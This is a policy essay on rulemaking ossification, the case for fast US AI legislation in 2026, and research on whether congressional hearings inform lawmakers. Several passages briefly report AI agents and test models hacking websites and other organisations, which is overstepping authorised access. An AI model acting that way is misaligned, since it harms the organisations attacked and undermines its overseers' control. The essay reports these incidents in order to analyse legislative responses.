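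Other evidence suggests that each check causes less delay than critics fear:

- The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) describes a 1992 study of 150 EPA rules, by Neil Kerwin and Scott Furlong, that found barely any link between White House review and how long a rule took.
- The Yackees calculated in earlier work that White House review of a proposed rule took 44 days on average under President Reagan and 48 under the first President Bush.
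- William Jordan followed 61 cases between 1985 and 1995 in which the main appeals court for federal regulation sent a rule back. In only five was the agency unable to recover at least part of what it had wanted.

Interior Department officials told the Yackees in 2010 that one of the worst delays came from the department's own lawyers, who put lawsuits ahead of reviewing new rules. Cutting the comment period would not shorten that delay.

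The newest test covers American state governments, which have many of the same procedures. *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states* (Yackee and Yackee, 2025) reports a survey of 1,460 agency leaders in all 50 states. Their answers suggested that state agencies issue many rules and do so quickly, and the paper concludes that people may exaggerate how much oversight procedures get in the way. However, the leaders were describing their own agencies, and they may not notice or admit that they avoid difficult rules.

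### Major rules, and rules that never start

Many critics of ossification worry about major rules rather than ordinary ones. In *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, a reply to the Interior study, Pierce (2012) says the problem lies with controversial, high-stakes rules, roughly the hundred a year that the White House calls economically significant. He accepts that agencies can issue the thousands of others quickly. The Interior Department mostly sets hunting seasons and lists endangered species, so it is a poor place to look for the problem.

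Pierce also objects that the Yackees measured time only from when the agency published its proposal. Judges can reject a final rule that differs too much from the proposal, so agencies do much of the work beforehand. Pierce cites a study of 90 EPA rules by Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters. On average, the agency took four years to produce a proposal and another year and a half to finish the rule, so counting only from the proposal misses nearly three quarters of the time. Pierce uses the same ratio to suggest that Interior rules might have taken six to eight years in total, but the comparison is weak because EPA rules on toxic air pollution need far more technical work than most Interior rules.

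Official figures also show long delays for difficult rules. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that 58 significant workplace safety standards issued between 1981 and 2010 took more than seven years on average, with a range of 15 months to 19 years. Those figures include work done before each standard was proposed, but they cover only one agency, which regulates contentious subjects.

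Other evidence on major rules is more favourable. The Yackees' 2010 study found that economically significant rules were no more likely than others to be delayed, although it too measured time only from the proposal. According to the Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification*, agencies had finished 61 major rules under the 2010 financial and health care reforms by the end of 2012. Agencies can evidently write major rules quickly when Congress has just told them to, but this is weaker evidence that they can respond quickly to problems that arise years later, when Congress has turned to other matters.

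Pierce also thinks that 1975 is the wrong dividing line, because courts had already made rulemaking difficult by then and the Supreme Court removed some of the obstacles in 1973 and 1978. He prefers to compare modern agencies with those of the nineteenth century. In 1852, after a series of fatal steamboat explosions, Congress created a board of inspectors to write rules for boilers and the people who operated them. The board had to give reasons for its decisions, but it had to follow no other procedure, and federal courts could not review its work. Within five years it had taken all the steps needed to make explosions less common. This is one success, and an agency with the same freedom could also have written bad rules that nobody could challenge.

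The hardest objection to answer is that studies like these miss rules that agencies never begin. Suppose an agency used to propose 80 routine rules a year and finish 76, and propose 20 contentious ones and finish 13, for an overall success rate of 89 per cent. New procedures then cut the success rate for contentious rules to 40 per cent, and officials stop proposing most of them. The agency still finishes 76 of its 80 routine rules, but it now proposes only five contentious ones and finishes two. Its overall success rate rises to 92 per cent, even though it finishes 11 fewer rules a year.

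The total number of rules can also rise for unrelated reasons. Much of the growth at Interior came from one agency, the Fish and Wildlife Service, after Congress passed the Endangered Species Act in 1973. McGarity told the Yackees that they should compare the number of rules with what agencies would have issued without the extra procedures, which might be impossible to test. The Yackees tried to allow for this by checking public opinion, and found no sign that the public wanted much more regulation after 1975 than before. Public opinion is only a rough substitute, because an agency can face a serious new hazard even when public demand for regulation hasn't changed.

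The Yackees did find a reason agencies might keep using notice and comment even when it is slow. None of the 11 Interior officials they interviewed in 2010 thought informal guidance could replace it, largely because courts gave much more weight to an agency's reading of a statute if that reading had gone through public comment. The Supreme Court ended that form of deference in 2024, so agencies now have less to gain from notice and comment.

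### Repealing rules without comment

Repeals complicate the claim that procedure favours inaction, because an administration that wants fewer rules faces the same obstacles. In a 1983 case about a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in cars, the Supreme Court held that an agency must meet the same standard to repeal a rule as to issue one. During President Trump's first term, appeals courts stopped the EPA from suspending limits on methane leaks from oil and gas sites, and the car safety agency from indefinitely postponing higher fines for missing fuel economy standards. Bagley cites both appeals court rulings as evidence that procedure can protect Democratic achievements.

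In an April 2025 memorandum, President Trump told agencies to repeal clearly unlawful rules, giving priority to those that conflicted with ten recent Supreme Court decisions. He told them to skip notice and comment wherever the law's "good cause" exception allowed, reasoning that comment is unnecessary if the law requires the repeal. But people often disagree about whether a rule is unlawful, and comments can help agencies find out. For example, a safety group might point out that a rule rests on a different statutory power from the one the Court narrowed.

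Courts have read the exception that lets agencies skip the comment period narrowly. In 2012 a federal appeals court struck down an EPA rule that let the truck-engine maker Navistar pay a penalty to sell engines that exceeded a pollution limit. The EPA had issued the rule without asking for comment, arguing that waiting would seriously harm the company. The judges ruled that one company's difficulties were not a good enough reason. An agency that loses such a case usually has to start again, so skipping the comment period can take longer than holding one.

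The second Niskanen essay favors keeping this kind of review. It credits the Administrative Procedure Act's basic protections, rather than the procedures added later, with most of the successful court challenges to abuses of power by the Trump administration.

But an administration that dislikes a rule can stop enforcing it instead of repealing it. This requires no comment period, and courts rarely review such decisions. Bagley notes that EPA enforcement actions against polluters fell sharply in the first Trump administration while the rules stayed on the books.

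## The case for passing AI legislation quickly

The complaints about ossification apply to laws on any subject. In autumn 2026, several members of Congress argued that AI in particular is changing so fast that a law passed at the usual speed would come too late to do much good.

### What the senators asked for

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote to congressional leaders in September to demand a vote on their bill to test advanced AI systems. Groups of AI agents had recently hacked into public websites, and the senators thought this settled any doubt about the damage agents could do. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) quotes their warning that "Congress cannot delay legislating to address frontier AI risks much longer". They added that industry-led evaluations were not enough.

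The two had introduced the bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), almost a year earlier. According to Legisletter's online summary, *S. 2938*, the bill would give the Energy Department 90 days to start a testing programme for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Nobody could deploy such a system without complying. The department would have until day 360 to send Congress a plan for a permanent framework.

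After Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, Senator Chris Van Hollen challenged Chuck Schumer for the leadership of the Senate Democrats. On 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote to both men, complaining that the Senate was acting too slowly on AI and asking for a regulation plan that the next leader could start on the first day (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). He argued that the risk of a catastrophe grows as models become more capable and that some of the consequences would be irreversible. He wanted outside evaluation of models and protection against cyberattacks and biological threats, and he suggested a possible ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable without human direction.

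Van Hollen replied three days later with a three-step plan: pass bipartisan AI bills, set up a joint committee, and have the existing committees oversee the industry more closely. He wants "enforceable guardrails today" while Congress works on a long-term framework (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). The bills would require independent evaluation of leading companies' models and make developers liable for the harm they cause. According to Bot Mutiny's *Van Hollen AI Plan* (2026), that liability would extend to risks from models still in development, but his letter has no bill text, cost estimate or penalty. Without those details, no one can yet say how good the quick rules would be.

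Popli (2026) reports in *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer* that Van Hollen also wants to change the Senate's procedures so that bills powerful companies oppose do not stall indefinitely. At a press conference, he compared the Senate to a glacier and the risks of AI to a rushing stream.

People who want quick action do not necessarily want fewer hearings. In August, after OpenAI and Anthropic announced that models they were testing had hacked other organisations, House members wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson asking him to schedule open hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies immediately (Office of Representative Casar, 2026). Van Hollen wants to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, an advisory body that Congress closed in 1995, and Hickenlooper suggested a select committee on AI. They object to bills sitting untouched for months, because nobody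 learns anything from that delay.

### The pacing problem

Technology changes faster than law does, which lawyers call the pacing problem. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026), an article in the Harvard Journal on Legislation, gives examples from biotechnology, where faster DNA processing left regulators applying old statutes or improvising with guidance documents. It also describes the Copyright Act of 1976, which Congress tried to write in terms that would suit any technology. Home video recorders and then digital streaming still led to disputes that nobody had foreseen.

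If a legislature delays, it may fail to act before the harm happens, which worries Hickenlooper, or it may act on an outdated description of the technology. For example, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill identifies dangerous models by the amount of computation used to train them. If developers learn to get the same abilities from less computation, some dangerous models will fall below the threshold, and this becomes more likely the longer the bill takes to pass.

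But a law passed quickly can still go out of date. If a threshold is obsolete in 18 months, Congress needs to pass the law soon and also needs a way to revise it, and revising it may be harder.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a related problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, governments can control it fairly easily but do not understand its effects well enough to know what to control. By the time the effects are obvious, the technology is so much a part of the economy that changing it is slow and expensive.

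Collingridge used the car as one of his examples. In the early years of motoring, a British Royal Commission thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads. A law based on that view would have dealt with dust and missed traffic deaths and air pollution. Decades later people knew about both, but by then they had built towns, jobs and family life around driving.

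Supporters of passing AI laws quickly can argue that AI gets harder to control over time. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can reliably take back every copy. As AI companies gain customers and money, they can also lobby harder against new duties. Opponents can reply that if Congress acts before the most important harms are clear, it might regulate the wrong problems.

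Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, because nobody can foresee which ones will turn out to be mistakes. This favours passing a law quickly if Congress could easily amend it, and waiting if the law would be harder to undo than the technology.

### A rule for deciding when to wait

A simple calculation can make the disagreement more precise. Suppose a law can have an effect for only T months, after which the technology or the danger will have changed too much. A hurried version has quality q, on a scale where 0 is no better than having no law and 1 is the best any law could do. Full procedure delays the law by d months and raises its quality by g.

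The hurried law is worth q × T. The careful law is worth (q + g) × (T − d), because it applies for fewer months. Waiting pays only if the careful law is worth more, which works out as

g/q > d/(T − d).

For example, let q be 0.6 and d be 12 months. If the law matters for 60 months, the right-hand side is 12/48, or 0.25, so procedure has to raise quality by more than 0.15. A few good hearings and a careful markup might do that. If the law matters for only 18 months, the right-hand side is 12/6, or 2, and the gain would have to exceed 1.2, but a law that starts at 0.6 can gain at most 0.4.

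| Months the law matters (T) | Gain needed to justify a 12-month delay | Gain needed to justify a 3-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1.20 (impossible) | 0.12 |
| 24 | 0.60 (impossible) | 0.09 |
| 30 | 0.40 (a perfect law) | 0.07 |
| 60 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| 120 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

If a law will matter for less than 30 months, a year's delay cannot be worthwhile, even if it produces a perfect law. But three months of hearings and committee work could be worthwhile even if the law matters for only 18 months. The urgency argument is therefore much stronger against a year in a queue than against a quick hearing and a markup. Reforms that cut the queue would help both sides, since they shorten the delay without reducing the gain from review.

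The rule leaves out the possibility that waiting will kill the bill. Solender observes that Congress now tends to pass large bipartisan laws after crises, such as the infrastructure and semiconductor laws that followed the pandemic. If alarm fades, the bill may lose votes. With a 20 per cent chance that the coalition breaks up during the year, the gain needed at 60 months rises from 0.15 to 0.34. But legislators who write a bill in a crisis know little, so the crisis that makes the votes available may also make q low.

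The rule also treats every month as equally important, whereas Hickenlooper thinks the danger is growing. A growing danger weakens his case for haste, because the months lost to procedure are then the safest ones. If the importance of each month rises linearly from zero, the first 12 months of 60 account for 4 per cent of the total, and the gain needed to justify waiting falls from 0.15 to about 0.03. With an 18-month delay, it falls from 1.2 to 0.48, which is still unattainable. His argument is stronger if the early months matter for Collingridge's reason, that rules are easier to impose before companies and customers settle into their habits.

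### When the hurried law is harmful or hard to remove

So far we have assumed that the hurried law is better than no law. If it is harmful on balance, every month of delay is a gain, however short T is.

Legislators usually will not know in advance whether a hurried law will do harm. Suppose there is a two-in-three chance that its quality is 0.6 and a one-in-three chance that it is harmful, at −0.6, for an average of 0.2. Suppose also that full procedure takes 12 months and does nothing except stop the harmful version, which raises the average to 0.4. Multiplying average quality by months in force, the two routes are equally good if the law matters for 24 months. At 18 months the hurried law is better, by 3.6 to 2.4, but at 60 months waiting is better, by 19.2 to 12. If the harmful version is as likely as the good one, the hurried law is worth nothing on average, and waiting is better whenever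 the law matters for longer than the delay.

Entrenchment matters because the rule assumes that Congress never replaces the hurried law, while Van Hollen's plan relies on replacing it. If Congress passes a law of quality 0.6 now and replaces it with the careful version after 12 months, the country gets the careful law on the same date as it would by waiting, plus 12 months of the hurried one. That beats waiting by 7.2 (0.6 × 12), whatever T is.

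The second law might never come, though. Legislators may feel that they have dealt with AI, and companies that have adapted to the first law may defend it. The gain needed to justify waiting at 60 months is 0.30 if there is an even chance of a replacement and 0.15 if there is no chance. So the case for "rules now, framework later" depends on whether the first law makes the second less likely. A sunset clause, like the seven-year limit in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, is one way to make Congress return to the subject.

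An entrenched law may also do damage after it stops being useful. Suppose a hurried law has a quality of 0.6 for 18 months, then goes out of date and does 0.1 of harm a month for five more years. That harm cuts its total value from 10.8 to 4.8. A careful law with a quality of 0.8 that arrived a year later and expired at the end of the same 18 months would also be worth 4.8. If the hurried law stayed in force any longer, it would be the worse choice, even though the useful period was very short.

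### How long a law would matter

Most of these results depend on T, and forecasters disagree by decades about the future of AI. Some think AI that can outperform skilled people at most kinds of work is decades away, which would give a law passed now many years to be useful.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, described much faster change in its 2025 scenario "AI 2027." In it, AI systems take over more and more of the work of AI research, which speeds up progress further, and AI becomes superhuman by the end of 2027.

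Suppose a law could pass in January 2027 and would matter until AI became superhuman. If AI became superhuman by the end of 2027, a law that took an extra year would come too late to matter. If AI became superhuman in January 2047, T would be 240 months, and a gain of just over 0.03 would justify the delay.

An AI law could stay useful after AI becomes superhuman. A duty to report dangerous test results, for example, might matter more once AI outperforms human researchers, provided that governments can still enforce it. But a computation threshold might go out of date in two years, even if superhuman AI is decades away.

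A legislator who finds both forecasts plausible still has to decide how to combine them. Suppose T is equally likely to be 18 months or 240. If each useful month counts equally, the average is 129 months, and waiting a year is worthwhile if the gain exceeds about 0.06. But if the same amount is at stake in both cases, such as the chance to prevent one catastrophe, only the share of the period the law covers matters. A 12-month delay leaves a third of the shorter period and 95 per cent of the longer one, so the gain has to exceed 0.34, close to the maximum. Someone who thinks a short timeline would also be more dangerous should require an even larger gain.

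### The case for relying on existing law

Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, draws the opposite conclusion from the pacing problem. He argues that if lawmakers cannot keep up with a technology, they should not write laws specific to it. A regulation aimed at one kind of online deception could be useless by the time it takes effect, and might block products that nobody has invented yet.

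He thinks that general law already covers most of the harm AI does. For instance, a person can be liable for publishing a false and damaging statement even if they didn't write it. A Georgia court once allowed a libel claim over a telephone directory that misprinted a car repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". By the same reasoning, a company could be liable if a defect in its chatbot's design produced a libel, or if it learned of the libel and kept publishing it.

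Liability for self-driving car accidents is harder to establish, because nobody may be able to tell which part of the system failed. But courts have faced similar problems before, and they can hold a manufacturer responsible without proof of carelessness, or presume carelessness when an accident is of a kind that rarely happens without it. Owners of Toyota cars that accelerated suddenly were allowed to pursue their cases even though their expert could not identify a specific software bug.

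Dickinson has several reasons for thinking that early statutes do harm:

- Legislators lack the information to write good rules, much of which is scattered among millions of people and emerges only as they use the technology.
- Large companies have the most to gain from shaping a technical statute, and may use it to keep out smaller rivals.
- Regulators tend to be too cautious. The Food and Drug Administration gets the blame if it approves a harmful drug, but few people notice the patients who suffer because it delayed a good one. An agency that approved AI models would face the same incentives.
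- Statutes are hard to repeal after the technology has moved on.

His main case study is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Congress passed it in 1986 to punish hackers, when few people used computers, and in 1996 extended it to almost any computer connected to the internet. The act made it a crime to "exceed authorized access" to a computer. As computers spread to every office, employers and prosecutors tried to apply that provision to workers who broke company rules about computer use. On the broadest reading, checking a personal social media account at work could be a federal crime. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in 2021, by six votes to three.

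The example is good evidence that a law can come to reach beyond its original purpose, but it is weaker evidence for leaving things to the courts. The phrase that caused the trouble was broad and flexible, and judges disagreed about its meaning for decades before the Supreme Court settled the question. The example doesn't support slower procedure either, since Congress would probably not have learned about smartphones from another year of hearings in 1986.

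Dickinson does not oppose all legislation, but when the facts are changing quickly he prefers standards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, to rules, such as a fixed speed limit. Congress might follow that advice by passing a short AI statute that required developers to take reasonable care in testing their models and left the details for later. Such a statute would last longer than one based on a computation threshold, though companies would find it harder to know whether they were complying.

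His argument also changes the break-even rule, which assumes that a country without a new AI law has no relevant law. If existing law achieves a quality of b, the gain needed to justify waiting is (q − b) × d/(T − d). With b at 0.5, q at 0.6 and a 12-month delay, the gain needed when the law matters for 18 months falls from 1.2, which is impossible, to 0.2. If existing law is as good as the hurried statute, no gain is needed to justify waiting.

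Existing law probably works well for libel, fraud and car accidents, where an injured person can sue and a company can pay. It is much less suited to a catastrophe, after which the developer might be bankrupt and money would be of little use to the victims. The government also doesn't learn from lawsuits what an unreleased model can do. Dickinson would let innovation go ahead until it demonstrably causes harm, but supporters of quick legislation think the summer's incidents have already shown such harm.

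Even the hacking law may not cover those incidents. One of its central offences applies to a person who "intentionally" accesses a computer without authorisation, and a company may not have intended its test model to break into anything. Hawley has proposed a separate law to make technology firms liable for attacks by their agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

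### The Speaker's and the president's objections

Republican leaders raised different objections. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes Speaker Johnson saying in September that AI companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate". He thought the industry's warnings about human extinction were overstated. He also said the United States would lose its lead over China if it imposed a moratorium on AI development.

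The argument about China is strongest against a moratorium. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would let companies keep developing models, but its testing programme could delay their release, depending on how quickly the Energy Department worked. Some supporters of regulation also want to stay ahead of China. *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the senator wants to race China while regulating the most advanced models like nuclear weapons and airplanes.

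A coalition of advocacy groups argued the opposite on self-regulation in a letter to Senate leaders the day after Johnson spoke. The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), welcomed the companies' voluntary commitments to be more open but noted that the companies themselves decide how far those commitments go. It asked for mandatory independent audits and standards set by the government. A company that tests carefully spends money and time, while a rival that doesn't can release its model first. Voluntary testing is therefore least reliable when competition is most intense, which is also when Johnson's worry about losing the race applies.

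Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, took a position between the two. He wanted the industry to write its own rules first and Congress to make some of them law, with consequences for companies that broke them. This could save legislators time, because engineers would draft the technical details. It would also let the companies decide first what counts as safe.

President Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. The second claim matters more for deciding whether to hurry, because it amounts to a claim that b is high. Hawley partly agreed. He said he thought the administration was already doing some AI testing informally, and he was glad of that, but he wanted a formal process so that the testing would continue. Under an informal programme, the president can stop testing at any time without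 asking Congress.

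## Whether hearings inform lawmakers

Several lawmakers who want quick AI laws also want more hearings about AI. Hearings can improve a bill only if witnesses bring useful information, members learn from it and someone then changes the text. Political scientists have good evidence on the information witnesses bring, some on whether members learn from it, and very little on whether bills change as a result.

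### Who testifies

Ban and colleagues catalogued the 755,540 witnesses who appeared at 74,082 congressional hearings between 1960 and 2018. They sorted the witnesses into 18 types by matching each witness's organisation with lists of lobbying clients, political donors and government agencies. The table shows these types, with the eight smallest combined.

| Type of witness | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
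| Federal agencies | Department of Defense | 25% |
| State and local government | A mayor | 11% |
| Congress and its support agencies | Congressional Budget Office | 10% |
| Membership associations | Veterans of Foreign Wars | 9% |
| Corporations | Ford | 9% |
| Think tanks and universities | MIT | 8% |
| Non-profit organisations | Environmental Defense Fund | 8% |
| Trade associations | Chamber of Commerce | 6% |
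| Citizens with no affiliation | A local resident | 3% |
| Labour unions | AFL-CIO | 2% |
| Eight smaller types | A hospital association | 9% |

Corporations, trade associations and farm groups together supplied 17 per cent of witnesses, about twice as many as think tanks and universities. Federal officials dominate the witness lists at Armed Services, while businesses have a larger presence at Energy and Commerce, which handles much of the House's technology legislation.

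The House science committee also came to rely more on industry. According to Roll Call's *When We Sideline Science, Our Democracy Suffers* (2014), the industry share of its witnesses rose from 18 to 28 per cent over five Congresses, under both parties. The academic share fell from 33 per cent in 2009–10 to less than 25 per cent in 2011–12. These figures are much older than the current interest in AI, and they come from a commentary critical of the trend. Industry witnesses may also know things nobody else does, such as how an unreleased model performed in testing.

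Counts like these leave out what members learn in private, for instance at the Senate's closed AI Insight Forums in 2023.

### Why there are fewer witnesses

The number of witnesses peaked in the 1970s and has since fallen to about a fifth of that level. John Rackey, Lauren Bell and Kevin Kosar, writing for the political science website Good Authority, counted 32,898 House witnesses in 1977–78 and 6,632 in 2015–16. The average per hearing fell from 17.1 to 4.2. Dividing the totals by the averages gives about 1,900 hearings in 1977–78 and 1,600 in 2015–16, so most of the decline came from shorter witness lists.

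Ban and her co-authors link the rise to a 1974 reform that created more subcommittees, and part of the fall to a 1995 reform that reduced their number. They also suggest that party leaders took power from committee chairs and that members had to spend more time raising money. Staff and lobbyists told Rackey and his colleagues that witnesses had become reluctant to appear. A former subcommittee policy director said that when the committee asked for a cabinet secretary, neither the secretary nor the deputy would come.

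Witness totals may overstate the harm of shorter lists. In a two-hour hearing, 17 witnesses get about seven minutes each, including questions, while four get half an hour each, which is enough time for members to examine a technical claim properly. But with only four seats, a chair can more easily leave out the one engineer who thinks the proposed test won't work.

### How much testimony is analytical

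To measure what witnesses contribute, researchers often use the political scientist Kevin Esterling's distinction between analytical and experiential testimony. Analytical testimony contains claims about a policy that evidence could prove wrong, such as that a test misses one dangerous model in five. Experiential testimony describes what has happened to somebody, as when a parent tells a committee how a child was harmed online. Both can be useful to legislators, but experiential testimony is better at showing that a problem exists than at showing which remedy would work.

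Esterling argued in his 2004 book *The Political Economy of Expertise* that interest groups can encourage Congress to use research, because they want the policies they support to succeed. He expected this to work best when the research was fairly settled, since groups then have less room to dispute it. Much of the research on AI risk is unsettled, so committees may find it harder to use.

Ban and colleagues measured the analytical content of testimony in House transcripts from 1997 to 2016 by calculating what share of each witness's words came from a list associated with reasoning and evidence. Federal officials and witnesses from think tanks and universities had the highest shares, while unaffiliated citizens and religious representatives had the lowest. The gap between officials and citizens was statistically clear but not very large, at about 32 words in an average testimony of 1,923.

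A word list cannot distinguish a correct forecast from one that is confident but wrong. In a later paper on federal officials, Ban, Park and You (2022) replaced the list with a model trained on human judgements of which statements were analytical. The model should identify analytical statements more reliably, but it does not check whether they are true either.

In their later book, *Hearings on the Hill*, Ban, Park and You found that testimony was more analytical when more members attended and spoke, and less analytical when the committee was more polarised. They also found that in House hearings on climate change, the types of witness who gave the most analytical testimony cited the most research. Higher attendance may not cause more analytical testimony, because members might turn up for subjects that are already technical. The result on polarisation is consistent with Park's laboratory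 experiment, in which disagreement between members could make hearings less informative.

### How chairs choose their witnesses

The committee chair has final control over the witness list, but since 1970 the minority party has had the right to call its own witnesses on at least one day of a hearing. Ban and her co-authors found that a chair's decision to seek analytical witnesses depended partly on whether the committee already had a bill.

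When House committees held hearings without a bill, they invited relatively more federal officials, researchers and corporations. When they considered a bill, they invited more witnesses and a wider range of them, with a larger share from unions, trade associations and membership groups. Ban and colleagues interpret this as a change of purpose. In their view, members first want to learn what might work, then who will support the bill, and the chair also wants to build a case for it.

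If that is right, a hearing on the text of an AI testing bill may come too late to collect much technical advice. But LegBranch's *Learning about legislative learning* describes a study of every House hearing on environmental protection from 1988 to 2014, which found that committees invited about one more environmental organisation, on average, when they had a specific bill. The researchers concluded that Congress turns to groups with expertise when it is ready to write a law.

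The two findings may be compatible, because many environmental groups have both scientists and large memberships, and a committee could invite them for either reason. The researchers' example shows how hard it is to tell which reason applies. A 2011 hearing on bills to protect tigers, turtles and other species had six witnesses, four of them from what they classed as environmental organisations, including Safari Club International, which represents hunters.

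Party politics also affects who is invited to testify. When the president's party did not control the House, the share of witnesses from federal agencies fell by 2.6 percentage points, or about 7.5 per cent of its usual level. The share from think tanks and universities rose by two points, from an average of 9.3 per cent, and the share from within Congress rose by about one point. The drop in agency witnesses was concentrated in subjects that the president emphasised in State of the Union speeches. From January 2027 Democratic committees will face a Republican president. If President Trump emphasises AI in those speeches, this pattern suggests that the committees will hear less from federal officials and more from outside researchers, who can be just as analytical but may not have seen the government's own test results.

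The most relevant finding for technology concerns the 1995 closure of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which Van Hollen wants to bring back. The committees that had used OTA most might have invited more outside scientists to make up for its loss. Ban and her co-authors compared two of these committees (Energy and Commerce; Science, Space and Technology) with the rest of the House over the three Congresses before the closure and the three after. The two committees had requested 55 OTA reports between 1990 and 1995, while Small Business had requested one.

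After 1995, the share of the two committees' witnesses who came from think tanks and universities fell by at least 24 per cent relative to the other committees, and it did not recover in the following Congresses. A likely reason is that committees need expert staff to find the right experts and make sense of their disagreements. However, House Republicans also cut committee staff in 1995, and a comparison based on two committees cannot fully separate the effects of losing the OTA from other changes that affected those committees more than others.

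### Speeches instead of questions

Witnesses at a hearing can give good testimony that nobody on the committee listens to. Members usually have five minutes each to question witnesses, and they can spend that time making a speech. Park calls this grandstanding, which means using a hearing to send political messages about an issue or a party.

In *When Do Politicians Grandstand?*, Park analysed 1,026,677 statements by members at 12,820 House hearings between 1997 and 2016. Online workers compared pairs of paragraphs from a sample of 3,000 and chose the one in each pair with more grandstanding. A computer model trained on those judgements then scored all the statements. The scores are relative, so they can be used to compare how much members grandstand but not to measure what proportion of a hearing is grandstanding.

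Members grandstanded more when they had less power to pass laws. Minority members grandstanded more than majority members, especially when one party controlled both the House and the presidency. Grandstanding was also more common among ordinary members of the most powerful committees, such as Appropriations and Ways and Means, where the chair proposes most of the important bills. It was more common, too, on committees dealing with foreign affairs and national security, where the president has most of the authority.

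The same member behaved differently in different committees, so personality does not fully explain the behavior. If Park is right, hearings will get worse as party leaders take more decisions away from committees, because ordinary members will have less to gain from learning about a bill they cannot change.

Lewallen, Park and Theriault (2024), in *Grandstanding in congressional hearings is not just about winning elections*, found more grandstanding at hearings about problems than at hearings about solutions or how to carry them out. The paper opens with a January 2024 Senate hearing where the heads of several technology companies testified about the exploitation of children on social media. Much of the coverage was about grandstanding. The open hearings that House members have requested with the heads of the largest AI companies could easily produce similar grandstanding.

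Committees bring in more researchers and officials before they have a bill, but many of those early hearings are about problems, and hearings about problems attract more speeches. This makes it harder to decide when to hold a hearing.

Expert witnesses do not necessarily get more serious questions. *Scientists in Congress*, a 2026 conference abstract by Ban, Park and You, reports that members of both parties grandstanded more when they questioned researchers, particularly when the researchers came from think tanks or the subject was polarised. Republicans grandstanded more than Democrats and engaged less with the analysis, especially when the witness came from a university. Members whose constituents had less formal education also grandstanded more towards researchers.

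Members may still learn something from hearings, because a member can make a speech for the cameras and also read the written testimony. But Park cites Ralph Huitt's study of Senate hearings on price controls in 1946, which found that members of the Banking and Currency Committee merely reinforced the views they had brought with them.

### Experiments on informing lawmakers

In 1971 the Texas House of Representatives unanimously commended Albert DeSalvo, the Boston Strangler, for his "unconventional techniques involving population control and applied psychology". The member who proposed the resolution was playing a prank on his colleagues. Zelizer (2018) uses the story in *Legislating while Learning* to introduce the question of whether legislators would take different positions if they knew more about what they were voting on.

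Ordinary records cannot show whether information changes lawmakers' decisions, because party leaders and committees decide when to share it and may do so when they expect it to win votes. Zelizer therefore gave information out at random. While working for a group of legislators interested in veterans' affairs in an unnamed Southern state, he met with about 75 legislators and briefed each of them on a random selection of bills, as he explains in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*. This let him compare how the same legislator treated bills with and without a briefing.

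In the first of these experiments, reported in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer 2018), briefings raised the chance that a legislator would publicly sponsor a bill by about five percentage points, or 60 per cent. They had the most effect on bills the legislator was already inclined to support. In other experiments, Zelizer found that legislators also took cues from close colleagues, and that group discussion seemed to make support for bills less partisan. The result on cues supports the idea behind the committee system, that a few informed members can influence the rest.

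The source of information seems to matter as much as its content. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, ran four experiments in two state legislatures. The first, in the same Southern legislature, involved 81 legislators and 16 veterans' bills. A legislative staffer and a citizen advocate gave the same policy information to different legislators in face-to-face meetings. The staffer's briefings raised support by about four points after adjusting for differences between the bills. The advocate, a disabled veteran with good connections in the legislature, met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him and had no detectable effect.

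In the other three experiments, a college's lobbyist and the president of a trade association emailed information about education funding to around 200 legislators in a Northern state and asked them to tweet their support. The information made no difference, and in the last experiment nobody tweeted. These are weaker tests, because emails are easy to ignore and tweeting is an unusual way to measure a legislator's position.

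The veterans' experiment is the most useful one for judging hearings. Camp and colleagues think legislators trusted the staffer because he was nonpartisan. This fits the theoretical prediction that members will discount a witness with a stake in the answer. On that view, an AI company's executive would persuade few members, while a government scientist or an adviser from a revived OTA might persuade more. But the experiment had only one staffer and one advocate, and the staffer may just have been better at explaining bills.

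Support is also an imperfect measure of success. In the earlier example of the testing rule, the engineer's evidence was valuable because it stopped bad bills. Zelizer's briefings mostly made legislators more willing to support bills, and he thinks they did so by reducing uncertainty. Legislators may have recognised good proposals they would otherwise have ignored, or any bill may gain support when somebody explains it.

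Evidence from Brazil goes further, because officials there had to put a policy into practice. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments covering 2,150 municipalities. In one, mayors were willing to pay to see the results of policy evaluations, and changed their beliefs when they saw them. They gave more weight to studies with larger samples but did not distinguish between studies from rich and poor countries.

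The other experiment concerned reminder letters to taxpayers, a cheap way to collect more tax. The researchers invited mayors to a session at a national convention that presented research on the letters, and gave them a printed summary. Informing mayors made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to use the letters. According to Columbia Business School's *Making academic research accessible can lead significant policy*, that was a 33 per cent increase, measured 15 to 24 months after the session. The two figures imply a rise from about 30 to 40 per cent.

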